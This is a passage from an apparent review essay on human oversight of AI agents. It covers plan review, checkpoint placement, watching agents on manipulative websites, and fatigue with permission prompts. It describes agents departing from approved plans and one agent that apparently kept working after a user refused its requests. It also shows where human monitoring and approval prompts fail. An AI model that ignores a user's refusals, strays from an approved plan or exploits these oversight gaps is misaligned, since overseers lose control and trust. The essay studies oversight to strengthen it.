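Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the questions about assumptions suited the material. Every step of a plan relies on some assumption, and a reader can ask what it is while looking only at that step. Answering a what-if question properly is harder, because the reader has to imagine a different plan and work out its consequences. In interviews with 12 other people, some described the what-if questions as a way of double-checking the plan's logic, so they may not have done much imagining.

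Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. To answer a what-if question, people chose the step they thought was most important and described what would go wrong without it. This directs attention to the steps that seem most valuable, and people can't choose a step that is missing from the plan.

The assumptions questions, by contrast, came with answers to choose from, and some of those answers hinted at the seeded error. In the council task, one possible assumption behind the final step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness." Anyone who remembered the brief could see from this answer what was missing. GPT-4o helped write the answers for each step, whereas the what-if questions used the same template for every task. The experiment may therefore have compared questions that contained clues with questions that didn't. An AI writing such questions about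 its own plan can't be expected to hint at a mistake it hasn't noticed.

People who answered both kinds of question came second in accuracy but did not differ significantly from any other group. The researchers suspect that two sets of questions divided people's attention. The what-if questions may also have added little once people had seen the clues. The assumptions questions always came first, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered.

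### Effort and helpfulness

Overall workload was about the same in all four groups (p = 0.39). People rated the assumptions questions as less demanding than the two sets together (p = 0.01), but not significantly less demanding than the what-if questions.

According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if questions more helpful even though the assumptions questions worked better, but the difference in helpfulness between these two groups was not significant. People rated both sets together as more helpful than the assumptions questions alone (p = 0.0001) or the what-if questions alone (p = 0.01), although answering both did not make them measurably more accurate. They may have taken the extra thinking as a sign that they were doing a better job.

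The interviews are also evidence against a general preference for what-if questions. Each of the 12 people tried the assumptions questions, the what-if questions and no questions. Six liked the assumptions questions best, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred none.

Five of the 12 people read the draft first and looked at the plan later, and another three consulted the plan only now and then. The interviews suggest that both kinds of question helped by leading people to examine steps they had skipped, and often to go back to the source text.

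### How far the result reaches

Three faulty plans are a small sample, and each had a different kind of error. The experiment can't show whether missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones, because the tasks also differed in length and subject. The council error is also debatable. The meeting transcript records a vote to close an alley but hardly any follow-up work, so a participant might reasonably have thought there were no action items.

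Participants also could not attempt the tasks themselves. Someone who had tried to summarise the meeting might have noticed the missing action items without any questions. This design meant everybody judged the same drafts, but it does not show how the questions compare with letting people try the task first.

Uneven dropout may have made the groups less comparable. The researchers assigned people to the four versions in rotation, so the groups should have started at almost the same size. Since 60 people finished without questions and only 45 finished with the assumptions questions, about a quarter or more of those assigned to the assumptions questions must have dropped out. If the least patient people left, the rest would have been more careful readers even if the questions had no effect. The assumptions questions can't have been the only reason people left, because 59 people finished the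 version with both sets of questions. The groups also differed in need for cognition, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

The most important limit for longer tasks is that every seeded error was in the plan and carried over into the draft. To keep the experiment manageable, the researchers left out cases where a good plan leads to bad work, but one seems to have occurred anyway. The council plan included a sound step about recording the decision and the vote, so no question about the plan could have exposed the draft's mistake. The draft described the motion as introduced by Councilmember Richardson and passed unanimously, but the transcript shows only that it carried.

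### Errors of planning and errors of execution

A planning error is a fault in the intended steps, so following them correctly still gives a bad result. An execution error occurs when the steps are sound but the AI carries one out wrongly or skips it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, separates the two by scoring a plan from 0 to 3 regardless of how the agent carries it out. The score also covers any revisions the agent makes to the plan along the way. In one example, an agent's tools failed and it produced an "updated" plan identical to the first, a planning error that nobody could have seen at the start.

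In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju separately varied people's involvement in planning and in execution. The 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights, in a simulated environment. Half could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the other half had to use it unchanged. Within each half, some people checked every action before the agent took it, and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. For the rest, the agent ran on its own. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. They earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

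Three of the six plans were flawed. The currency plan, for example, put two exchanges into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The table shows the results for people who couldn't change the plan or its execution.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
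| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ was close to zero). The plans' clear, logical structure may have made them convincing, according to He and colleagues.

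Being able to edit the plans did not improve people's judgment of them. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a lower-quality one. In each of the four groups, about 50% of judgments met this standard. A person who trusted all six original plans would also have scored about 50%.

A weakness of this measure is that the researchers asked people whether the plan would produce a correct outcome but scored their answers by the quality of the plan. People who trusted the plan for the Japan trip therefore counted as well calibrated, although the trip almost always went wrong.

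### Editing plans and checking actions

Editing slightly improved the worst plan but made the good ones somewhat worse. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. Most people never noticed that the step needed splitting. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." On the three sound plans, editing lowered the average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, because some people removed or changed necessary details. Success on the alarm task was 89% to 95% with the original plan and 75% to 82% in the groups that could edit it. This is underreliance, since people replaced correct work with their own mistakes.

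Checking each action made the biggest difference on the Japan trip. The plan correctly included a step for choosing an itinerary, but the agent chose one that didn't match the request. When people checked each action, the share of correct outcomes rose from 6% to 23% with the original plan, and from 3% to 22% among people who had been able to edit it. More than three-quarters of these people still got a wrong result, even though the agent had stopped and shown them its choice.

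Across all six tasks, involvement made no significant difference to the share of correct outcomes, which was highest (56%) for people involved in both stages and lowest (47%) for those who only edited plans. It also didn't help people judge whether to trust an outcome. About 65% of these judgments were right in every group. People who were involved found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

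People could not go back to the plan once the agent had started, so they could not repair some errors. For example, a person who noticed during the currency task that the second exchange was missing could not add a step for it.

### What an approved plan tells a person

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much it helps to have people approve plans. If people had let the agent run only the plans they trusted, about 54% of the outcomes would have been correct, the same as with no review. If they had judged every plan correctly and run only the three sound ones, 66% would have been correct. The remaining third would still have been wrong because the agent made mistakes in executing sound plans, which no review of the plan could catch.

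The proportion was similar across the whole experiment. The agent had a top-quality plan in 717 tasks and failed 235 of them. In about half of these failures, it chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as which itinerary to book. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. The second kind is usually easier to notice because something stops working, whereas a booking for the wrong itinerary looks like a successful one.

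The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, and a current model would make far fewer mistakes on tasks this simple, but agents still depart from their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of a plan. The agent did not always follow the plan it was given, although periodic reminders of the plan reduced the violations. A standard plan helped the agent fix more problems, while a poor plan led to worse results than having no plan.

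*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 standing instructions that programmers had left for agents in their projects against the changes the agents actually made. Average compliance was 59.8%, and agents tended to follow an instruction either every time or never. These instructions were general rules about how to work, not approved plans for particular tasks, so the figure can't be applied directly to approved plans. It does show that agents can fail to follow clear written instructions.

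A plan can also be wrong for reasons that its text doesn't reveal. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who write software with agents. One described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was documented only in another team's wiki, so someone who read just the plan would have had no reason to object.

Five of the ten had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. That can be a sensible way to divide effort if the later check takes place. But Felder and colleagues also cite interviews in which some experienced developers assumed the agent had followed the approved plan, and so reviewed its code less closely. A team with both habits may check neither the plan nor the code properly.

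Felder and colleagues built WAYPOINT, a system that replaces the usual block of text with a structured plan. The plan lists the agent's assumptions before work begins, and developers can challenge any of them, edit a phase or add acceptance criteria (conditions the finished software must meet). The researchers compared WAYPOINT with the ordinary planning modes of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in a study with 16 developers.

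With WAYPOINT, developers commented more often on what the software should do and how to verify it, and less often on how the plan was presented. They felt more in control but spent longer on the review. These results describe what developers paid attention to and don't measure how many errors they caught. But an acceptance criterion has a clear advantage over a bare approval because it can be tested even if the agent departed from every step of the plan. For example, if a developer writes that a cancelled order must trigger a refund, someone can check whether it does.

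## Checkpoints and live monitoring during an agent's task

Reviewing the plan can't catch mistakes in carrying it out, so someone also has to check the work itself. They can do this after the agent finishes, at planned checkpoints where the agent stops and asks for a check, or throughout the task by watching the agent's screen.

### How people trace an agent's mistake

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first observed eight people using three existing agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step in the first task, but waited until the agent had finished in the other four.

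Most of them worked in the same order. First they *confirmed*, comparing the final screenshot with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem, usually by skimming the whole run and then going through it from the beginning to find the first bad step. They *corrected* the agent by telling it what to do instead, then waited while it *redid* the work from that step on.

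The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one booking, the agent listed clicking the date 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July, so anyone who read only the list would have missed the error.

Seven of the eight participants disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work, but six said that being free to step in at any time left them unsure when to look. They also didn't want to check everything, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

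### Where to put the checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a scheduling problem, in which the aim is to place checkpoints so that the whole task takes as little time as possible. The model needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the agent gets a step right;
- t_confirm, the time a person needs to check the state of the work at a checkpoint;
- t_diagnose, the time needed to inspect one earlier step while looking for the error;
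- t_correct, the time needed to tell the agent what to change;
- t_redo, the time the agent needs to repeat one step.

Suppose a person has verified everything up to step i and the next checkpoint is at step j. If all steps are alike, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T[i, j] = t_confirm + p^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1)(1−p) × [(m−i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j−m+1) × t_redo + V(m−1)]

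where the sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j that could contain the first error. V(k) is the expected time still to come after step k if the remaining checkpoints are in the best places. The middle term covers the case where the check finds nothing wrong. The sum covers the cases where it does, and the person then has to inspect m−i steps and wait for the agent to redo j−m+1 of them.

A program works backwards from the last step, which always has a check, and for each earlier step finds the next checkpoint that gives the smallest T. The formula leaves out the time spent wording corrections, because every error needs a correction no matter when it is found. It also leaves out the agent's first run through the task, which takes equally long under any schedule.

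The steps don't have to be equally reliable. In one simulation of a 16-step task, steps 6 to 9 had only a 75% chance of success, and the program put more checkpoints there.

### Twenty steps, checked in three ways

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. In one of the paper's simulations, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10 seconds.

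Say the agent makes a mistake at step 3. If the person checks after step 5, they spend 9 seconds inspecting three steps, and the agent spends 30 seconds redoing steps 3 to 5. If they check only after step 20, the agent spends 180 seconds redoing 18 steps.

The table averages over all the places where errors can occur, including the redone steps. It leaves out the 200 seconds of the first run and the time spent wording corrections, and it assumes the person checks again at the same checkpoint after each repair.

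| Check | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 210.5 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 224.2 |
| After every five steps | 50.5 | 8.9 | 31.6 | 91.0 |
| At the end | 20.5 | 24.7 | 110.5 | 155.7 |

Checking every step is slower than checking once at the end, because the person spends too much time confirming work that is nearly always right. With these numbers, the best evenly spaced schedule is a check every five steps. Choosing a new checkpoint after each repair, as the full model allows, would save less than three more seconds.

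A more reliable agent needs fewer checkpoints. In the paper's 16-step simulation, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of its steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right. This rule makes sense if the only consequence of an error is the time spent repairing it. It would be a bad rule for an error such as a payment to the wrong person, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions might need a compulsory check however reliable the agent is.

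### What the 48-person experiment measured

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Forty-eight participants from a university community supervised a simulated agent whose errors the researchers had fixed in advance. The tasks were shopping from a list (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and Overcooked (16 steps). Everyone did each kind of task once with checkpoints and once with only the final check, and the error came at the same point both times. A seventh trial contained no error, so that people wouldn't expect one every time.

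Checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. It depended mostly on where in the task the error occurred. Checkpoints reduced completion time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The average is probably too favourable to checkpoints, because all 144 pairs of trials (three per participant) contained an error. At the step accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and a checkpoint in those runs would only add time. The reported times also don't seem to fit together. Six trials at the reported average would last about 25 minutes, but the reported session length is about 15 minutes, so the researchers may have calculated some of the agent's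 running time instead of having participants wait through it.

Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and the same share agreed that checkpoints reduced errors. But the main outcome was time, and the results don't include how many errors people caught with either schedule. People spent 38% less time on each check with checkpoints, since they had fewer steps to think about. They may have checked the shorter stretches of work more thoroughly, or just more quickly.

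Participants didn't always judge well when to check. They wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, but the agent often got that task wrong.

### When a check misses the error

In the model, a check always reveals whether the work so far is correct, so every step before a passed check counts as correct. People also never reject good work. The researchers' own observations contradict the first assumption. In 5 of the 40 trials with real agents, participants failed to identify an error. Two involved hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that something was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct it later.

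Those eight people were thinking aloud for researchers who had asked them to check. Ordinary users may well miss more, as most people did when they checked each action on the Japan trip in the experiment by He and colleagues. People may not know that they are missing things, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a preliminary study of 12 people that they could describe paying less attention to an AI's work but might not notice when they were doing it. (How many errors reviewers miss in finished work is a later subject.)

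Suppose a check catches only half of errors, and nobody rechecks steps that have passed. Each step has a 95% chance of being right the first time, a 2.5% chance of being wrong and slipping through, and a 2.5% chance of being caught and redone. The probability that a step ends up right is therefore 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.025), or about 97.4%, and the probability that all 20 do is 59%.

| Check | Extra seconds, all errors found | Extra seconds, half found | Tasks right at the end, half found |
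|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 224 | 212 | 59% |
| After every five steps | 91 | 64 | 59% |
| At the end | 156 | 70 | 59% |

The checkpoint schedule does not change how many tasks end correctly, because each error gets one chance of being caught wherever the checkpoints are. Under every schedule, tasks also finish faster when reviewers miss errors, because nobody spends time repairing them. In an experiment that measured only time, reviewers who missed errors would look better than those who caught them.

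Checkpoints could still improve accuracy if a short stretch is easier to check than a long one. If they raised the share of errors found from half to three-quarters, 77% of tasks would end correctly. They would also help if people noticed old mistakes at later checkpoints. With four checkpoints, people would have four chances to catch an error made in the first five steps. If each check independently missed half of such errors, only one in 16 would get past all four. But the interface in the experiment listed actions the person had already confirmed as correct, which gives them little reason to recheck those actions. So whether checkpoints help people catch errors depends on what happens at each check, which the experiment didn't measure.

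### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

The alternative to checkpoints is to watch the agent all the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, that required a person to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested a simple version of this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Each site used one of 16 kinds. One had a pre-ticked box consenting to personalised advertising, another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart, and a third hid a clause about data sharing deep in its terms.

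Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and oversaw the agent Operator on the other eight. They didn't know that the study was about dark patterns. They oversaw the agent by watching a recorded video of its work, which they could pause. Letting the video continue counted as approving what the agent was doing, and skipping the task counted as rejecting it. They couldn't take over and do a step differently.

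Tang and colleagues write that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for a dark pattern when overseeing the agent than when working alone. But their data show an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four and a worse result in two. Each number comes from only about 11 people, so the results for individual tasks are rough. On average across the 16 patterns, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and about 85% of the time when overseeing the agent.

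The researchers had already run Operator by itself on the same sites, which helps show how much of this improvement came from the person. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Human oversight looks less effective when the results are split into these two groups.

| Dark patterns avoided | Person alone | Person overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
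| The 5 where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

If the recorded runs went the same way as the earlier ones, a person could have scored 100% on the 11 patterns by letting every video play, because the agent avoided the manipulation without help. On the other five, the outcome depended on the person's decision. People did better on these than when they worked alone, but they still failed to avoid the manipulation almost half the time.

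Results varied a lot among those five. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the ticked box and from 45% to 82% for a consent question full of double negatives. It rose only from 20% to 33% for the hidden clause, and it fell from 40% to 25% for a site that pressed people to create an account. Some participants who worked alone had accepted that pressure as normal practice. When an agent pauses, users can see that a decision is needed, but they still lack the information that the website has hidden.

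The gains also came partly from general caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed it. For the hidden clause and the account form, skipping the task was the intended way to succeed. Every site in the study was manipulative, so the experiment couldn't measure how often participants would reject honest sites. It therefore can't show how much of the gain came from recognizing manipulation better and how much from rejecting more readily.

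Other studies suggest that people aren't very reliable judges of such sites. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of dark patterns by themselves, about the same as the best agent (68.3%). In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people fell for about a third of the dark patterns, while the agents fell for more than 70%. Someone who watches a weak agent has more mistakes to correct, but would probably have made some of them too.

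### What watching does to attention

Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues said they had noticed no dark pattern in 59% of cases when they worked alone and in 66% when they oversaw Operator. The gap is small, and part of it could be because the agent had avoided the manipulation, leaving less to notice.

The interviews give better evidence that attention narrowed. Participants followed the product or browser tab that the agent had picked and ignored the rest of the page. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and saw that they might be too small. This participant would not have chosen them. This problem differs from anchoring on a recommendation shown beside a case, where the person can still look at the whole case, because an agent that moves through a website also determines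 which pages the person sees.

The screen made the work harder. It showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight of the 22 people described switching back and forth, often missing an action because the display changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something. One assumed it had bought the cheapest product. Working out the agent's reasons leaves less time for the website. Participants suggested that the agent handle routine steps, such as filling in forms, but offer a few options whenever there was a real choice to make.

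Each of these people watched only eight recordings, and few users are likely to watch that closely every day. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. The people interviewed for the same study tended to supervise the agent less as they became more confident in it, and several skipped the reasoning it displayed because it took too long to read. Besides watching the agent, the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the work afterwards.

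### Asking at the right moment

If nobody can watch everything, the agent could call for a person only when it matters. One way to choose the moment is to learn from when people step in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 runs in which 20 people used a web agent and could take over at any point. Participants took over to correct mistakes, break the agent out of a loop, add preferences they hadn't mentioned, or deal with awkward parts of a page such as drop-down menus.

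Some people rarely intervened while the agent worked, some stepped in briefly and handed control back, others repeatedly swapped control with it, and a fourth group took over late and finished the task themselves. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict these interventions. When they built the predictions into an agent, users rated it 36.8% more useful.

A system trained this way learns when people step in, which isn't the same as when something is wrong. If people regularly overlook a ticked consent box, the training data will contain no interventions there, and the agent will learn not to stop. It could become more convenient to use but pause for help when people least need a reminder.

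An alarm based on signs of trouble in the run avoids this problem. *CURA* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer. When its signal crosses a set threshold, a second AI system looks at the task, the recent steps and the current screen, then sends the agent a short correction or makes it plan again. At that threshold, the alarm would have gone off in 46 of 290 successful runs (16%). These false alarms are little burden for an AI supervisor, but a person would have to look into each one, and the test didn't measure how well people do that.

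*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, in which 48 people supervised agents on the live web under four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how much work people handed over and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they could correct one they saw. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but didn't improve people's success at stopping them as much. Participants' accounts suggest that having the controls wasn't enough because people intervened only if they could recognise that a risky moment called for a decision.

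Some checkpoints have to come before the action. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, a checkpoint comes after the agent has done the work, which is fine for filling a shopping cart but too late for sending an email. Operator therefore also asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences. People can tire of these requests and start approving them without reading them, a weakness that both Anthropic and Perplexity have acknowledged, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

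## Repeated permission prompts in a coding agent

A coding agent runs commands on its user's computer, and a wrong command can delete files or leak private data. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code therefore waits for the user to click "approve" before it runs a command or changes a file. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these permission prompts a day. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so someone who approves everything will almost always be right.

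### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice a dangerous command among repeated permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could never run.

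Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a language model that allows or blocks an agent's actions without asking the user. The reviewer blocked 89% of them. The post gives two of the four counts inside this table (800 and 6), and the other two follow from the totals.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
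|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed. Having them check every command that the reviewer let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The share of dangerous commands that people refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

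### Limits of the tester study

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. How well the figure describes developers at work is much less certain.

The testers had little to lose because nothing in the test environment belonged to them, whereas a developer may know that a folder holds the only copy of a month's work. Higher pay made people more careful in the maze experiments, so real stakes might raise the refusal rate. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

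It is also unclear how much the testers knew about such commands. The post's text calls them "paid professional testers", but a chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) calls them "paid developers". The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

More importantly, the post doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers can't calculate their discrimination (d′). If they refused 3% of safe commands, the overall refusal rate among Claude Code's users, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused 0.5%, it was about 1.5, and if they refused 13.6%, it was zero. The automated reviewer's 89% has the same problem, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

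Fading attention is only one possible explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%. Each tester met only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures come from different people, and the post doesn't say whether Anthropic randomized the prompt's position. Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 29% of dangerous commands, the other half click quickly and refuse 5%, and neither rate changes during a session. Early on, when both groups are present, the average refusal rate would be 17%. If only the quick clickers got through more than 50 prompts, the late rate would be 5%, even though nobody's attention had changed.

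Even if the same people did refuse less over time, they may not have become worse at recognising danger. Someone who refuses 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones has a d′ of about 0.9, and so does someone who refuses 5% of dangerous commands and 0.5% of safe ones. A person who moved from the first pair of rates to the second would have changed only their response bias, but they would approve as many dangerous commands as if a loss of skill had caused the same drop in refusals.

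Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product. On 14 August 2026, the automated reviewer became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Willison, a software developer, readily accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's other main claim, that the reviewer protects users from malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

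People can do considerably better than 13.6% in other conditions. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied all 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's instructions and about 6% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. However, they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven were for actions the user hadn't asked for, so they had good reason to keep checking.

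### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a user who read them all and rejected only those 10 would approve 99%, while a user who approved everything without reading would approve 100%.

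| | Careful person | Careless person |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused (of 10) | 9 | 0 |
| Safe commands refused (of 990) | 21 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves an even higher share of actions, around 99%, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The rate is high because most of the actions it reviews in ordinary work are safe. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

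Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, and suggests that people look harder at plans. They may well do so, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. Frequent rejection also doesn't prove that people judge plans well, since people in the earlier experiments on plan review could barely tell flawed plans from sound ones.

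The settings users choose are stronger evidence that many of them don't want to review each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If only of those with a rule, the shares of all active users would be about half as large. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

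These rules also make the approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that people still see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen the range of actions the system allows without asking. A person who clicks "always allow" to dismiss a harmless request may also be approving a dangerous one that comes weeks later.

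Some experienced users may be replacing approval with another kind of oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic usage data in which new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with roughly 750 sessions behind them. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5%. They were stepping in when something looked wrong rather than checking every action beforehand. Stepping in later works only for mistakes they can see and undo in time.

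In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without permission prompts, which contributed to the misuse. Among the cases with information about recovery, 40% were beyond repair. People rarely write public reports about sessions that go well, so these figures can't be used to estimate how risky it is to switch the prompts off.

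### Security warnings and rare targets

Before coding agents existed, researchers studied a similar problem in web browsers, which warn people about dangerous sites but usually let them click past the warning. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent 60 people simulated phishing emails, which imitate a trusted company to steal passwords. When the browser blocked the page with a warning that people had to answer, 79% heeded it. Only one person heeded a warning that didn't interrupt them.

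Interruptions don't always work as well in daily use. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Akhawe and Felt, measured responses to more than 25 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked past at most a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. But they clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings that it couldn't verify a site's identity. These warnings often have a harmless cause, such as an expired certificate. Firefox users clicked past only a third of the equivalent warnings, so the design of the warning mattered too.

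Permission prompts are more like the certificate warnings than the malware warnings. A malware warning means that something is probably wrong, whereas a permission prompt means only that the agent is trying to do something, and the person has to work out whether it is dangerous.

Repetition makes this worse through habituation, in which people respond less to something they have seen many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure habituation over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people also became less likely to heed permission warnings when installing apps on their phones. Both experiments followed the same people over time, which avoids the tester study's weakness of comparing different people at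 different points.

The rarity of errors would remain a problem even if every prompt looked new. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and others found that when targets are rare, people mostly shift their threshold for reporting one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

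Up to a point, this shift is reasonable. By the formula for β* in the first section, a person who expects one dangerous command in 1,000 should refuse only when the evidence favours danger by at least 999 to 1, if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If approving a dangerous command does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to about 1 to 1. People learn from years of harmless prompts that danger is rare, but they learn very little about how much harm a mistake would do. In the test environment, where mistakes did the testers no harm, approving quickly may have been sensible.

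### How developers say they decide

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study that combined 18 interviews with a survey, also asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time, and one interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

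People probably overestimate how carefully they read permission prompts. In the screening for a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Neither study compared people's answers with what they did.

Of the practitioners, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. They also said they considered whether an action fitted the task. Being selective is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works only if people can tell at a glance which requests need a closer look. In the tester study, people approved most of the commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

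The survey results are also a reason to interpret the 13.6% cautiously. 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers were in such an environment, so some of them may have noticed the dangerous command and approved it because they assumed it could do no damage.

One interviewee refused several permission requests while fixing a program, and the agent eventually stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or had ignored the reason for the refusals.

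### Giving the review to another model

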